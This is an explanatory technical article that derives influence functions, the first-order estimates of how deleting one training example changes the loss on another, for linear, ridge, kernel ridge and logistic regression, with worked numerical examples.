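# How one training example affects the loss on another: decomposing influence into residuals, feature similarity and the Hessian

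## What it means for one training example to influence another

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had carried slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the method to study how much an estimate depends on single observations, and machine learning researchers now use it to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. They usually use it to estimate how much the loss on one example (a measure of the model's error on it) would change if another example had been left out of training. For linear and logistic regression, this estimate splits into three parts: how badly the model fits each of the two examples, how similar their features are, and how the curvature of the training loss reweights that similarity. The same split holds only approximately for deep networks.

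The influence of training example a on example b is a first-order estimate of how the loss on b would change if the model were retrained without a. Suppose we train a model on all N examples and record its loss on b, then delete a, retrain, and record the loss on b again. The removal effect of a on b is the second loss minus the first. It is positive if a was helping b and negative if a was harming it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, framed the question as this counterfactual and identified the computation required as the obstacle. Measuring the removal effect of every training example takes N more training runs, and one of their datasets had 55,000 images. Influence avoids this retraining because it can be estimated using only the model already trained.

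### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model has parameters θ, a list of p numbers that training adjusts. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example i. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta).$$

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its p partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At the minimiser $\hat\theta$, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The gradients of the individual losses, $g_i=\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$, are usually not zero, but they sum to zero.

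The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of L at $\hat\theta$. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary second derivative, which measures the curvature of L at its minimum. With many parameters, multiplying H by a small step gives the change in the gradient over that step. The influence formula uses the inverse, $H^{-1}$, to go from a change in the gradient to the step that produces it.

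### Deriving the formula

Deletion is all or nothing, while calculus needs a quantity that varies smoothly. The derivation therefore gives a's loss a small extra weight ε and follows the minimiser as ε changes:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\{L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_a(\theta)\}.$$

At ε = 0, this is the original model. At ε = −1/N, the extra term cancels a's share of the average and leaves the losses of the other N − 1 examples. Their sum is still divided by N rather than N − 1, but a constant factor does not change where the minimum is (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*). Removing a is therefore a finite step along the path $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$.

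Every point on the path is a minimiser, so the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero there:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_a(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Since this holds for every small ε, the left side has derivative zero with respect to ε. The product and chain rules give

$$\left[\nabla^2L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell_a(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_a(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

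At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket vanishes and the first is H. What remains is a linear equation for the slope of the path, with the solution

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_a.$$

Following that slope as far as ε = −1/N gives the estimated shift in the parameters when a goes:

$$\hat\theta_{-a}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_a.$$

By the chain rule, a small shift in the parameters changes b's loss by the inner product of b's gradient with the shift. Hence

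$$\ell_b(\hat\theta_{-a})-\ell_b(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,g_b^{\top}H^{-1}g_a.$$

The left side is the removal effect of a on b, and the right side is the influence.

The formula's shape can also be understood from how the gradients balance. With all examples present, they cancel at $\hat\theta$. Without a, the remaining losses have gradient $-g_a/N$ there, so $\hat\theta$ is no longer a minimum. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into the step that restores the balance (a Newton step), and b's gradient converts that step into a change in b's loss.

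Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which it predicts for every example, and its loss is half the squared error. The training targets are 0, 1 and 5. The best θ is their mean, 2, so the residuals (target minus prediction) are −2, −1 and 3. Each example's gradient is its residual with the sign reversed, and the Hessian is 1. The formula then gives the influence of the 5 on the 0 as ⅓ × 2 × (−3) = −2, which suggests that the 5 raises the loss on the 0. Retraining without the 5 confirms this, since the mean drops to 0.5 and the loss on the 0 falls from 2 to 0.125, a removal effect of −1.875.

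The formula's result is close partly by luck. The formula makes two linear approximations, one to the path of the parameters and one to b's loss. Here the first gives a shift of −1 when the real shift is −1.5, and the second ignores how b's loss levels off as the prediction approaches its target. These two errors partly cancel. In ordinary training sets N is large, so deleting one example moves the parameters very little and both errors tend to shrink. For least squares, an exact formula for deletion also exists, so the first approximation is convenient but not necessary.

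### What the derivation assumes

The argument requires three conditions. First, the loss must have continuous second derivatives in the parameters. The hinge loss of a support vector machine does not, because it has a kink where its two straight pieces meet. Second, the trained parameters must be at a stationary point, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. A run that stops early does not reach one. Third, the Hessian H must have an inverse. If two features are copies of each other, an unregularised linear model can shift weight between them without changing its loss, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction and H has no inverse.

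Under these conditions, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the path $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ exists near ε = 0 and has a slope there. Heo and colleagues assume only these conditions. Koh and Liang, and Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) in *RelatIF*, make the stronger assumption that the loss is strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, so retraining the model to convergence must end at the point the formula is meant to predict. Koh and Liang also assume that H is positive definite, meaning that the average loss curves upwards in every direction.

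If the Hessian is invertible but the loss is not convex, the formula still describes how one particular stationary point moves as a's weight changes, but a fresh training run might not find that point. Deep networks violate convexity, and often the other conditions too, so only experiments can show how well the formula agrees with retraining for them.

### Sign convention

In the formula above, a positive influence means that a helps b, but the literature has no settled convention. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative of b's loss with respect to ε, which is $-g_b^{\top}H^{-1}g_a$. Extra weight on a helpful example lowers b's loss, so helpful examples have negative influence under this definition. Multiplying the derivative by −1/N estimates the effect of removing a. Barshan and colleagues reverse the derivative's sign but leave out the factor 1/N. Heo and colleagues use the form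 given here and allow any smooth function of the parameters in place of b's loss.

In one of Koh and Liang's case studies, training examples had both positive and negative influence on a single prediction. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving three returners among four children, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. They chose one of these misclassified children as b and computed the influence of every training patient. The four children in the training set had influences 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest. In the sign convention used here, the one child who had not returned had a strongly positive influence on b, and the other three had strongly negative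 ones. The fitted coefficients did not single out the indicator for being a child, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients.

### Test examples, training examples and self-influence

In that study b was a test example, which is the common case. Nothing in the derivation requires it. Example b enters only through the gradient of its loss at $\hat\theta$, so it may equally be another member of the training set, or a itself. The last choice gives the self-influence,

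$$\frac{1}{N}\,g_a^{\top}H^{-1}g_a,$$

an estimate of how much worse the model would do on a if it had never trained on it. When H is positive definite the self-influence cannot be negative. The true removal effect of a on itself cannot be negative either, provided that both training runs reach their minimum. The retrained parameters fit the other N − 1 examples at least as well as the old ones did; if they also fitted a better, they would beat $\hat\theta$ on the full training set, and $\hat\theta$ would not have been the minimiser. In the toy case the self-influence of the 5 is 3, while retraining raises its loss by 5.625. The estimate has the right sign and is much too small, as one might expect when the deleted example made up a third of the data.

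An example with large self-influence is one that the model fits only because it was in the training set, and mislabelled examples are often like this. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random tenth of a training set of 4,147 emails, some of them spam, and simulated a person who checks emails one by one and corrects any wrong label. Checking in descending order of self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking by highest training loss or at random. Training loss alone is a weaker guide because it measures how badly the model fits an email but not how much the email changed the model.

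Barshan and colleagues observed that the same few outliers and mislabelled examples tend to rank as the most influential for many unrelated test inputs, which makes them poor explanations of any particular prediction. They proposed relative measures of influence, one of which divides the influence of a on b by the square root of a's self-influence, so that an example no longer ranks high merely because it moves the whole model. They tested these measures on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, by taking the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence selected 4,869 distinct images, while the relative measures selected 26,430 on average.

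### Symmetry

The order in which one takes two derivatives makes no difference, so the Hessian is a symmetric matrix, and so is its inverse. It follows that

$$g_b^{\top}H^{-1}g_a=g_a^{\top}H^{-1}g_b.$$

The estimated influence of a on b equals that of b on a, but the actual effects of removing them can differ. In the toy case, the estimated influence between the 0 and the 5 is −2 in either direction. Deleting the 5 changes the loss on the 0 by −1.875, as above, but deleting the 0 raises the mean to 3 and changes the loss on the 5 by −2.5. The 5 is further from the mean, so deleting it shifts the parameter more (by 1.5, compared with 1 for the 0), and the curvature term that the linear estimate leaves out grows with the square of the shift.

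If b is a test example, the effect of removing b on a's loss is undefined, because b was never in the training set. The symmetric formula still has a meaning, because adding b to the training data with weight 1/N would lower a's loss by the same amount, to first order.

Symmetry also saves a lot of computation. We can compute $H^{-1}g_b$ once for the example b of interest, then take its inner product with each training gradient, instead of solving for the parameter shift of every training example. Koh and Liang compute influence this way.

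### Two meanings of "pairwise"

Influence in the sense used so far is pairwise because it measures how removing one example from the training set affects the loss on another. Work on groups of examples uses "pairwise" to mean removing two examples, a and b, and measuring the loss on a third example, c.

The first quantity does not determine the second. The influence formula estimates the effect of removing a and b together by adding their separate influences on c, which ignores any overlap between them. Heo and colleagues give the example of two near-duplicates, where each looks highly influential on its own, yet adding both to the training data has roughly the same effect as adding one. To account for this overlap, they expand c's loss to second order, which introduces an interaction term for the pair. Here, "the influence of a on b" refers only to the first quantity, and "interaction" refers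 to the second.

### Origins of the method

Statisticians studied this idea more than forty years before machine learning researchers took it up. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied what is essentially its first derivative, to see how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in that distribution. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife (1972) had already used a similar idea. For regression, Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. The measure combines the size of the point's residual with the variances of the residuals and of the predicted values, so a bad fit alone does not make a point influential. The formula for the parameter shift, $-H^{-1}g_a$, was already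 a textbook result when machine learning researchers adopted it, and Koh and Liang credit it to Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

These statisticians worked with small datasets. A 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg used 24 observations and 10 parameters, few enough for a computer to invert the Hessian directly. The number of operations needed to form and invert it grows as $Np^2+p^3$, which is impractical for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang's contribution in 2017 was largely a way to avoid this computation. They use only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and never build the matrix itself. Iterating these products gives an approximation to $H^{-1}g_b$, which they use to estimate the influence of every training example on b.

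## Linear regression: residuals and leverage

For linear regression with squared error, the influence formula reduces to a product of three numbers, and an only slightly longer formula gives the exact effect of removing a training example. We can therefore calculate the error of the first-order estimate, and see what it depends on, without retraining the model.

Each example i has a feature vector $x_i\in\mathbb{R}^p$ and a target $y_i$. The model predicts $\hat y_i=x_i^\top\hat\theta$, the residual is $r_i=y_i-\hat y_i$, and the loss is $\ell_i=\tfrac12r_i^2$. We delete example j and measure the loss on example i, so j corresponds to a in the general formula and i to b.

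### Influence for squared error

Differentiating the loss once gives the gradient $g_i=-r_ix_i$, which is the feature vector multiplied by the residual with its sign reversed. Differentiating again gives the matrix $x_ix_i^\top$, which depends on the features alone. If X is the N × p matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, the Hessian of the average loss is $H=\frac1N X^\top X$, and the influence of j on i is

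$$\frac1N\,g_i^\top H^{-1}g_j=\frac1N\,(r_ix_i)^\top\,N(X^\top X)^{-1}(r_jx_j)=r_i\,r_j\,h_{ij},\qquad h_{ij}=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_j.$$

The minus signs cancel, and so do the factors of N. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same product for a closely related model. It defines the residual as prediction minus target, which reverses the sign of both residuals and so leaves their product unchanged.

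The residual $r_j$ scales example j's effect on the fit. If the model already predicts $y_j$ exactly, j has no influence on any other example. The Hessian-weighted similarity $h_{ij}$ determines how much j's effect on the fit changes the prediction for i. The residual $r_i$ converts that change into a change in loss, and the same change in prediction affects the loss more when the prediction is further from its target. When $h_{ij}$ is positive, j lowers the loss on i if $r_i$ and $r_j$ have the same sign, and raises it if their signs differ.

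### The hat matrix and leverage

The number $h_{ij}$ also has a meaning that does not involve deletion. At the minimum the gradients sum to zero, which gives $X^\top(y-X\hat\theta)=0$ and hence $\hat\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. The vector of all N predictions is therefore

$$\hat y=Py,\qquad P=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Statisticians call P the hat matrix because it turns y into $\hat{y}$. They usually write it as H, which here stands for the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is $h_{ij}$, so the Hessian-weighted similarity of training examples i and j is the weight of example j's target in the prediction for example i. The diagonal entry $h_{jj}$ is the leverage of example j, the weight of its target in its own prediction.

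The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the main properties of leverage from two facts about P. It is symmetric, and multiplying it by itself leaves it unchanged, because a model fitted to its own predictions reproduces them. Reading off a diagonal entry of $P=P^2$ gives

$$h_{jj}=h_{jj}^2+\sum_{i\neq j}h_{ij}^2.$$

Since the sum cannot be negative, $h_{jj}\geq h_{jj}^2$, so every leverage lies between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to p, so their average is p/N.

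Rearranging the same equation shows that the squared similarities between example $j$ and the other examples sum to $h_{jj}(1-h_{jj})$. An example with low leverage therefore has a small $h_{ij}$ with every other example.

Leverage depends only on the features, not on the targets. If the model includes an intercept, then $h_{jj}=\frac1N+\frac{D_j^2}{N-1}$, where $D_j$ is the Mahalanobis distance of j's features from their mean, which accounts for the features' variances and correlations. A high-leverage example therefore has unusual features, whether or not the model fits it well.

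A large dataset lowers the average leverage, but some examples can still have high leverage. If an indicator feature equals 1 for k examples and 0 for the rest, each of those k examples has a leverage of at least 1/k, however large N is. Koh and Liang's hospital data included four children, so an unregularised least-squares fit with an indicator for children would have given each of them a leverage of at least ¼.

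### The exact effect of deletion

Deleting j removes its row from X, which turns $X^\top X$ into $X^\top X-x_jx_j^\top$. Write $A=X^\top X$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind in terms of the old inverse:

$$(A-x_jx_j^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}+\frac{A^{-1}x_jx_j^\top A^{-1}}{1-h_{jj}}.$$

The refitted parameters are this inverse times $X^\top y-x_jy_j$. Multiplying out, and using $A^{-1}X^\top y=\hat\theta$ and $x_j^\top\hat\theta=\hat y_j$, we get

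$$\hat\theta_{-j}=\hat\theta+A^{-1}x_j\left[\frac{\hat y_j}{1-h_{jj}}-y_j-\frac{h_{jj}\,y_j}{1-h_{jj}}\right]=\hat\theta-\frac{r_j}{1-h_{jj}}A^{-1}x_j.$$

Taking the inner product with $x_i$ gives the change in the prediction for i:

$$\hat y_i^{(-j)}-\hat y_i=-\frac{h_{ij}\,r_j}{1-h_{jj}}.$$

This result is exact. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) traces it to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book. It also holds when $x_i$ is the feature vector of a test example. It requires only that $X^\top X$ is invertible and that $h_{jj}$ is not 1. If an example has leverage 1, it is the only one that determines some combination of the parameters, so removing it leaves the least-squares problem without a unique solution.

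The first-order estimate of the same change is $-h_{ij}r_j$, without the denominator. The denominator appears because deleting j removes both its gradient and its contribution to the curvature, $x_jx_j^\top$. The loss is then flatter in the direction of $x_j$, so the parameters move further before the remaining gradients balance. The influence formula omits this extra movement because it keeps the old Hessian. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) explains that a similar relation, which uses the Hessian of the remaining examples, holds up to a small error for other smooth losses.

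We can also follow the prediction while j loses its weight gradually, as *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) does for the parameters. If j keeps a weight of 1 − t, the prediction for i has moved by

$$-\frac{t\,h_{ij}\,r_j}{1-t\,h_{jj}}.$$

The slope of this path at t = 0 is $-h_{ij}r_j$, and the influence estimate is a linear extrapolation from there to t = 1. The actual path gets steeper as j loses weight, and it curves more when j has higher leverage.

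Setting i = j in the exact formula shows that removing j from the training set increases its residual from $r_j$ to $r_j/(1-h_{jj})$. This left-out residual is the model's error on j when trained without it. Removing j therefore changes the prediction on any other example i by $-h_{ij}$ times the left-out residual. An example with high leverage can have a small ordinary residual because it pulls the fit towards itself, and dividing by $1-h_{jj}$ undoes that effect.

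### Why the two directions differ

Deletion changes the residual on i from $r_i$ to $r_i+d$, where $d=h_{ij}r_j/(1-h_{jj})$. Its loss changes by $\tfrac12(r_i+d)^2-\tfrac12r_i^2=r_id+\tfrac12d^2$, so the exact removal effect of j on i is

$$\frac{r_i\,r_j\,h_{ij}}{1-h_{jj}}+\frac{h_{ij}^2\,r_j^2}{2(1-h_{jj})^2}.$$

The numerator of the first term is the influence, which is the same in both directions. The denominator contains only the leverage of the deleted example, so if we delete $i$ instead and measure the loss on $j$, it becomes $1-h_{ii}$. When the two leverages differ, the first term is larger when we delete the example with higher leverage.

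The second term adds to the asymmetry because it contains the square of the deleted example's residual. In the earlier toy case with targets 0, 1 and 5, every leverage is ⅓, so the first term for the pair 0 and 5 is −3 whichever one we delete. The second term is 1.125 when we delete the 5 and 0.5 when we delete the 0.

When influence is positive, the estimate never exceeds the true effect, because dividing by $1-h_{jj}$ and adding the squared term in the formula both make the true effect larger. When influence is negative, the estimate can be too high or too low, because the division makes the true effect more negative while the squared term makes it less negative.

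### An example with five points

Take five examples with two features each and no intercept. Their inputs are (1,0), (1,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), and their targets are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 1. Then

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad (X^\top X)^{-1}=\frac17\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top y=\begin{pmatrix}11\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fitted parameters are (16/7, 13/7). The predictions are 16/7 for each of the first three points, 29/7 for point 4 and 13/7 for point 5, which leaves residuals of −9/7, −2/7, 5/7, 6/7 and −6/7. The hat matrix is

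$$P=\frac17\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2&1&-1\\2&2&2&1&-1\\2&2&2&1&-1\\1&1&1&4&3\\-1&-1&-1&3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first three points have leverage 2/7, and points 4 and 5 have leverage 4/7. Together the leverages make 2, the number of parameters.

Consider points 3 and 4. Both targets lie above the predictions and $h_{34}$ is 1/7, so each point should help the other. The influence in either direction is

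$$\frac57\times\frac67\times\frac17=\frac{30}{343}\approx0.087.$$

If point 4 is deleted, only the first three points involve the first parameter, which becomes the mean of their targets, 2. Only point 5 involves the second parameter, which becomes 1. The prediction for point 3 falls from 16/7 to 2, which matches the change given by the deletion formula, $-\frac17\cdot\frac67\big/\frac37=-\frac27$. The loss on point 3 rises from 25/98 to 1/2, so the removal effect is 12/49, or about 0.245.

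If we delete point 3 instead, refitting gives the parameters (2, 2). The prediction for point 4 falls from 29/7 to 4, and its loss rises from 18/49 to 1/2. The removal effect is 13/98, or about 0.133.

Leverage accounts for most of the difference between 0.245 and 0.133. Dividing the influence by 3/7 for point 4 gives 0.204, and dividing it by 5/7 for point 3 gives 0.122. The squared terms add 0.041 for point 4 and 0.010 for point 3. Point 4's leverage also makes the prediction for point 3 fall faster as point 4's weight is removed. Removing the first half of the weight lowers the prediction by 0.086, and removing the second half lowers it by a further 0.2.

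The table compares influence with the removal effect for three pairs of points, in both directions. The removal effects come from refitting, and the deletion formula gives the same values.

| Point deleted | Parameters after refitting | Loss measured on | Loss before | Loss after | Removal effect | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (2, 1) | point 3 | 0.255 | 0.500 | 0.245 | 0.087 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | point 4 | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
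| 5 | (2, 3) | point 1 | 0.827 | 0.500 | −0.327 | −0.157 |
| 1 | (2.8, 1.6) | point 5 | 0.367 | 0.180 | −0.187 | −0.157 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | point 1 | 0.827 | 0.500 | −0.327 | −0.262 |
| 1 | (2.8, 1.6) | point 3 | 0.255 | 0.020 | −0.235 | −0.262 |

Points 1 and 5 have no feature in common, so their inner product, a measure of raw similarity, is 0. But $h_{15}$ is −1/7, and deleting either point lowers the loss on the other. They are connected through point 4, which has both features and a high target. Point 5 has a low target, which pulls the second parameter down. The first parameter must then be larger to keep the prediction for point 4 high, and this raises the prediction for point 1, which is already too high. Without point 4, $X^\top X$ would be diagonal and $h_{15}$ would be zero.

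Points 1 and 3 have identical features but lie on opposite sides of the fit, so training on either one raises the loss on the other. Their leverages are equal, and the difference between −0.327 and −0.235 comes entirely from the squared term. The estimate of −0.262 understates the first effect and overstates the second.

Leverage can even change which example appears to matter most to itself. The self-influence of an example is $h_{jj}r_j^2$, which is 0.472 for point 1 and 0.420 for point 4. The actual removal effects are 0.793 and 1.633. Point 1 has the larger residual and ranks first by self-influence, but the model depends much more on point 4 for its fit there. Benihaddadene and colleagues give the ratio of the exact effect to self-influence:

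$$\frac{1-h_{jj}/2}{(1-h_{jj})^2}.$$

For point 1 it is 1.68 and for point 4 it is 3.89. With a leverage of 0.01, it would be about 1.015.

Deleting an example also changes the leverages of the remaining examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) derives the updated values. Here, deleting point 4 raises the leverage of point 5 from 4/7 to 1, so the effect of deleting both points cannot be worked out from the effects of deleting each one alone.

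### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds the penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, with λ > 0, to the sum of the losses, which keeps the parameters small. In the formulas, $A=X^\top X+\lambda I$ replaces $X^\top X$, so $h_{ij}=x_i^\top A^{-1}x_j$. The Sherman–Morrison step still works, so the influence and the exact removal effect otherwise keep their form. Every leverage is now below 1, so refitting after deleting an example always has a unique solution. The leverages add up to less than p.

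With λ = 1, the five-point fit has parameters (27/14, 19/14). The leverage of point 4 falls from 4/7 to 3/7, while $h_{34}$ happens to stay at 1/7. According to the formula, deleting point 4 lowers the prediction for point 3 by 3/7, from 27/14 to 1.5. Refitting without point 4 gives the parameters (1.5, 0.5) and the same prediction for point 3.

Benihaddadene and colleagues use this form to study tabular foundation models, which are networks that predict labels for new rows of a table from labelled rows in their input, without updating any parameters. They fit a ridge regression to a network's internal representations of the rows, with one output per class, so the product of two residuals becomes the inner product of two residual vectors. They gave wrong labels to 20% of the labelled rows in each of 38 datasets and ranked the rows by self-influence. A randomly chosen mislabelled row ranked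 above a randomly chosen correctly labelled row with a probability of 0.88 for one network and 0.89 for the other. The second network's representations have 512 dimensions, so with 4,096 labelled rows, the most they used, the average leverage is below ⅛, and the first-order estimate is much closer to exact deletion than in the five-point example.

The product form depends on keeping the whole penalty when we delete an example. If the penalty is part of each example's loss, every gradient gains a multiple of $\hat\theta$, and the influence no longer splits into residuals and similarity. Benihaddadene and colleagues show that DETAIL, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, includes the full penalty in each example's loss. Its score therefore estimates the joint effect of deleting the example and dropping the regularisation. In the label test DETAIL scored 0.47 and 0.37, where chance is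 0.5. We can't attribute these scores to the penalty alone, because Zhou and colleagues designed DETAIL for language model prompts, which contain far fewer examples.

### Kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression can also be written entirely in terms of inner products between examples. Multiplying out both sides confirms that $(X^\top X+\lambda I)X^\top=X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)$. Moving each bracket to the other side as an inverse, and multiplying by X on the left, gives

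$$X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad K=XX^\top.$$

The left side is the ridge version of the hat matrix. The right side depends on the features only through K, the N × N matrix of inner products $x_i^\top x_j$. Kernel ridge regression replaces those inner products with a kernel $k(x_i,x_j)$, a function that gives the inner product between transformed features. There can be infinitely many transformed features, since the method never has to compute them.

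The predictions are $Sy$, where $S=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ has entries $s_{ij}$. The influence of $j$ on $i$ is $r_ir_js_{ij}$, and deleting $j$ changes the prediction for $i$ by $-s_{ij}r_j/(1-s_{jj})$. For a test input, the row of its kernel values with the training inputs, multiplied by $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, replaces a row of $S$. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) derives both the estimate and the exact change in loss. The exact change has the same two terms as in least squares, with the left-out residual in place of $r_j/(1-h_{jj})$.

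The kernel k and the weight $s_{ij}$ measure similarity differently. In the five-point example with λ = 1, the kernel value between points 1 and 5 is 0, but $s_{15}$ is −1/14 because the inverse of $K+\lambda I$ also depends on the other examples, as the inverse Hessian does in the original form.

The exact formula also shows what happens when the regularisation is weak. The training residuals are $\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, and $1-s_{jj}$ is λ times the j-th diagonal entry of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. If K is invertible, both go to zero as λ does, because the model comes to fit every training target exactly. The factor λ cancels from their ratio, so the left-out residual

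$$\frac{r_j}{1-s_{jj}}=\frac{\left[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y\right]_j}{\left[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

approaches a finite value that is generally not zero. The influence of a training example on a test example therefore vanishes even where deleting it would change the test loss considerably. Zhang and Zhang likewise conclude that the first-order estimate is inaccurate under weak regularisation.

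Computing S requires solving a system with N unknowns instead of p, which takes less computation when the model has more parameters than there are training examples. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) derives a corresponding form of influence for any loss that is convex in the model's outputs. The system to solve grows with the number of examples times the number of outputs per example, so the method suits large models with small datasets.

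## Logistic regression: label agreement, prediction error and similarity

Logistic regression predicts which of two classes an example belongs to. Its influence formula has the same three factors as in linear regression, but the label alone determines the sign of the residual, because every label is either 0 or 1. Unlike in linear regression, the Hessian depends on how well the model fits the data, so the formula for deleting an example is no longer exact.

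### Deriving the decomposition

Each example has a feature vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 0 or 1. The model computes a score $z_i=x_i^\top\theta$, the logit, and converts it into a probability that the label is 1:

$$p_i=\sigma(z_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}.$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In terms of the logit, this is

$$\ell_i=-y_i\log p_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)=\log(1+e^{z_i})-y_iz_i.$$

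The first derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p_i-y_i$, and the second is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Because the logit is linear in the parameters, the chain rule gives

$$g_i=(p_i-y_i)\,x_i=-r_ix_i,\qquad \nabla^2\ell_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $r_i=y_i-p_i$ is the residual. The gradient has the same form as in linear regression. The second derivative has an extra factor, $p_i(1-p_i)$.

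Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a ridge penalty $\frac\beta2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. (The penalty λ on the sum of the losses in the previous section corresponds to β = λ/N.) The Hessian is then

$$H=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\beta I.$$

As Heo and colleagues point out, no term in the sum can contribute negative curvature, so H is positive definite whenever β > 0. Setting ε = −1/N still cancels only a's loss and leaves the penalty in place, so the general derivation holds. Substituting the gradients gives the influence of a on b:

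$$\frac1N\,g_b^\top H^{-1}g_a=\frac1N(p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\,x_a^\top H^{-1}x_b=r_a\,r_b\,h_{ab},\qquad h_{ab}=\frac1N\,x_a^\top H^{-1}x_b.$$

Koh and Liang derived the same result with labels of plus and minus one. Write $s_i=2y_i-1$ for such a label. Their loss is $\log(1+e^{-s_iz_i})$, and their influence is

$$-s_a\,s_b\;\sigma(-s_az_a)\;\sigma(-s_bz_b)\;x_b^\top H^{-1}x_a.$$

The quantity $q_i=\sigma(-s_iz_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The product $s_iq_i$ is $1-p_i$ when $y_i=1$ and $-p_i$ when $y_i=0$, so in both cases it equals $y_i-p_i=r_i$. Their expression is therefore $-r_ar_b\,x_b^\top H^{-1}x_a$, and multiplying it by −1/N to convert from their sign convention gives the formula above. Their Hessian weights, $\sigma(z_i)\sigma(-z_i)$, equal $p_i(1-p_i)$. They write the Hessian without a ridge term, which corresponds to β = 0.

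Their notation separates each residual into a sign and a size:

$$\text{influence of } a \text{ on } b=(s_as_b)\times(q_aq_b)\times h_{ab}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ. The second measures how badly the model fits the two examples, and the third is their Hessian-weighted similarity.

### Label agreement and prediction error

In logistic regression, unlike linear regression, the label determines the sign of the residual. The probability $p_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the residual is positive for label 1 and negative for label 0. The product $r_ar_b$ is therefore positive exactly when the labels agree. If $h_{ab}$ is positive, a lowers the loss on b when their labels agree and raises it when they differ.

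Suppose a training example a and a test example b both have label 1, and the model predicts label 1 with probability 0.9 for a and 0.6 for b. Their residuals are 0.1 and 0.4, and the product is 0.04. If b's label were 0 instead, the model would be the same because b is a test example, so b's residual would be −0.6 and the product −0.06.

Deleting a changes b's probability in the same way whichever label b has. When $h_{ab}$ is positive, the probability falls, which raises the loss if b's label is 1 and lowers it if the label is 0. The loss changes more for label 0 because the model fits that label worse, and the loss is steeper where the fit is worse. The two products cancel when weighted by the model's probabilities for b's label: 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.

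The table gives the residual, the loss and the curvature weight $p(1-p)$ for several predictions.

| Probability of label 1 | Actual label | Residual | Loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 | 4.61 | 0.0099 |

Examples with higher loss have larger residuals, but the residual grows more slowly than the loss. Between the last two rows, the loss doubles while the residual grows by only a tenth. A residual cannot exceed 1 in size, so a confidently mislabelled example has at most twice the residual of an example the model is undecided about. In linear regression, an extreme target can produce a residual of any size.

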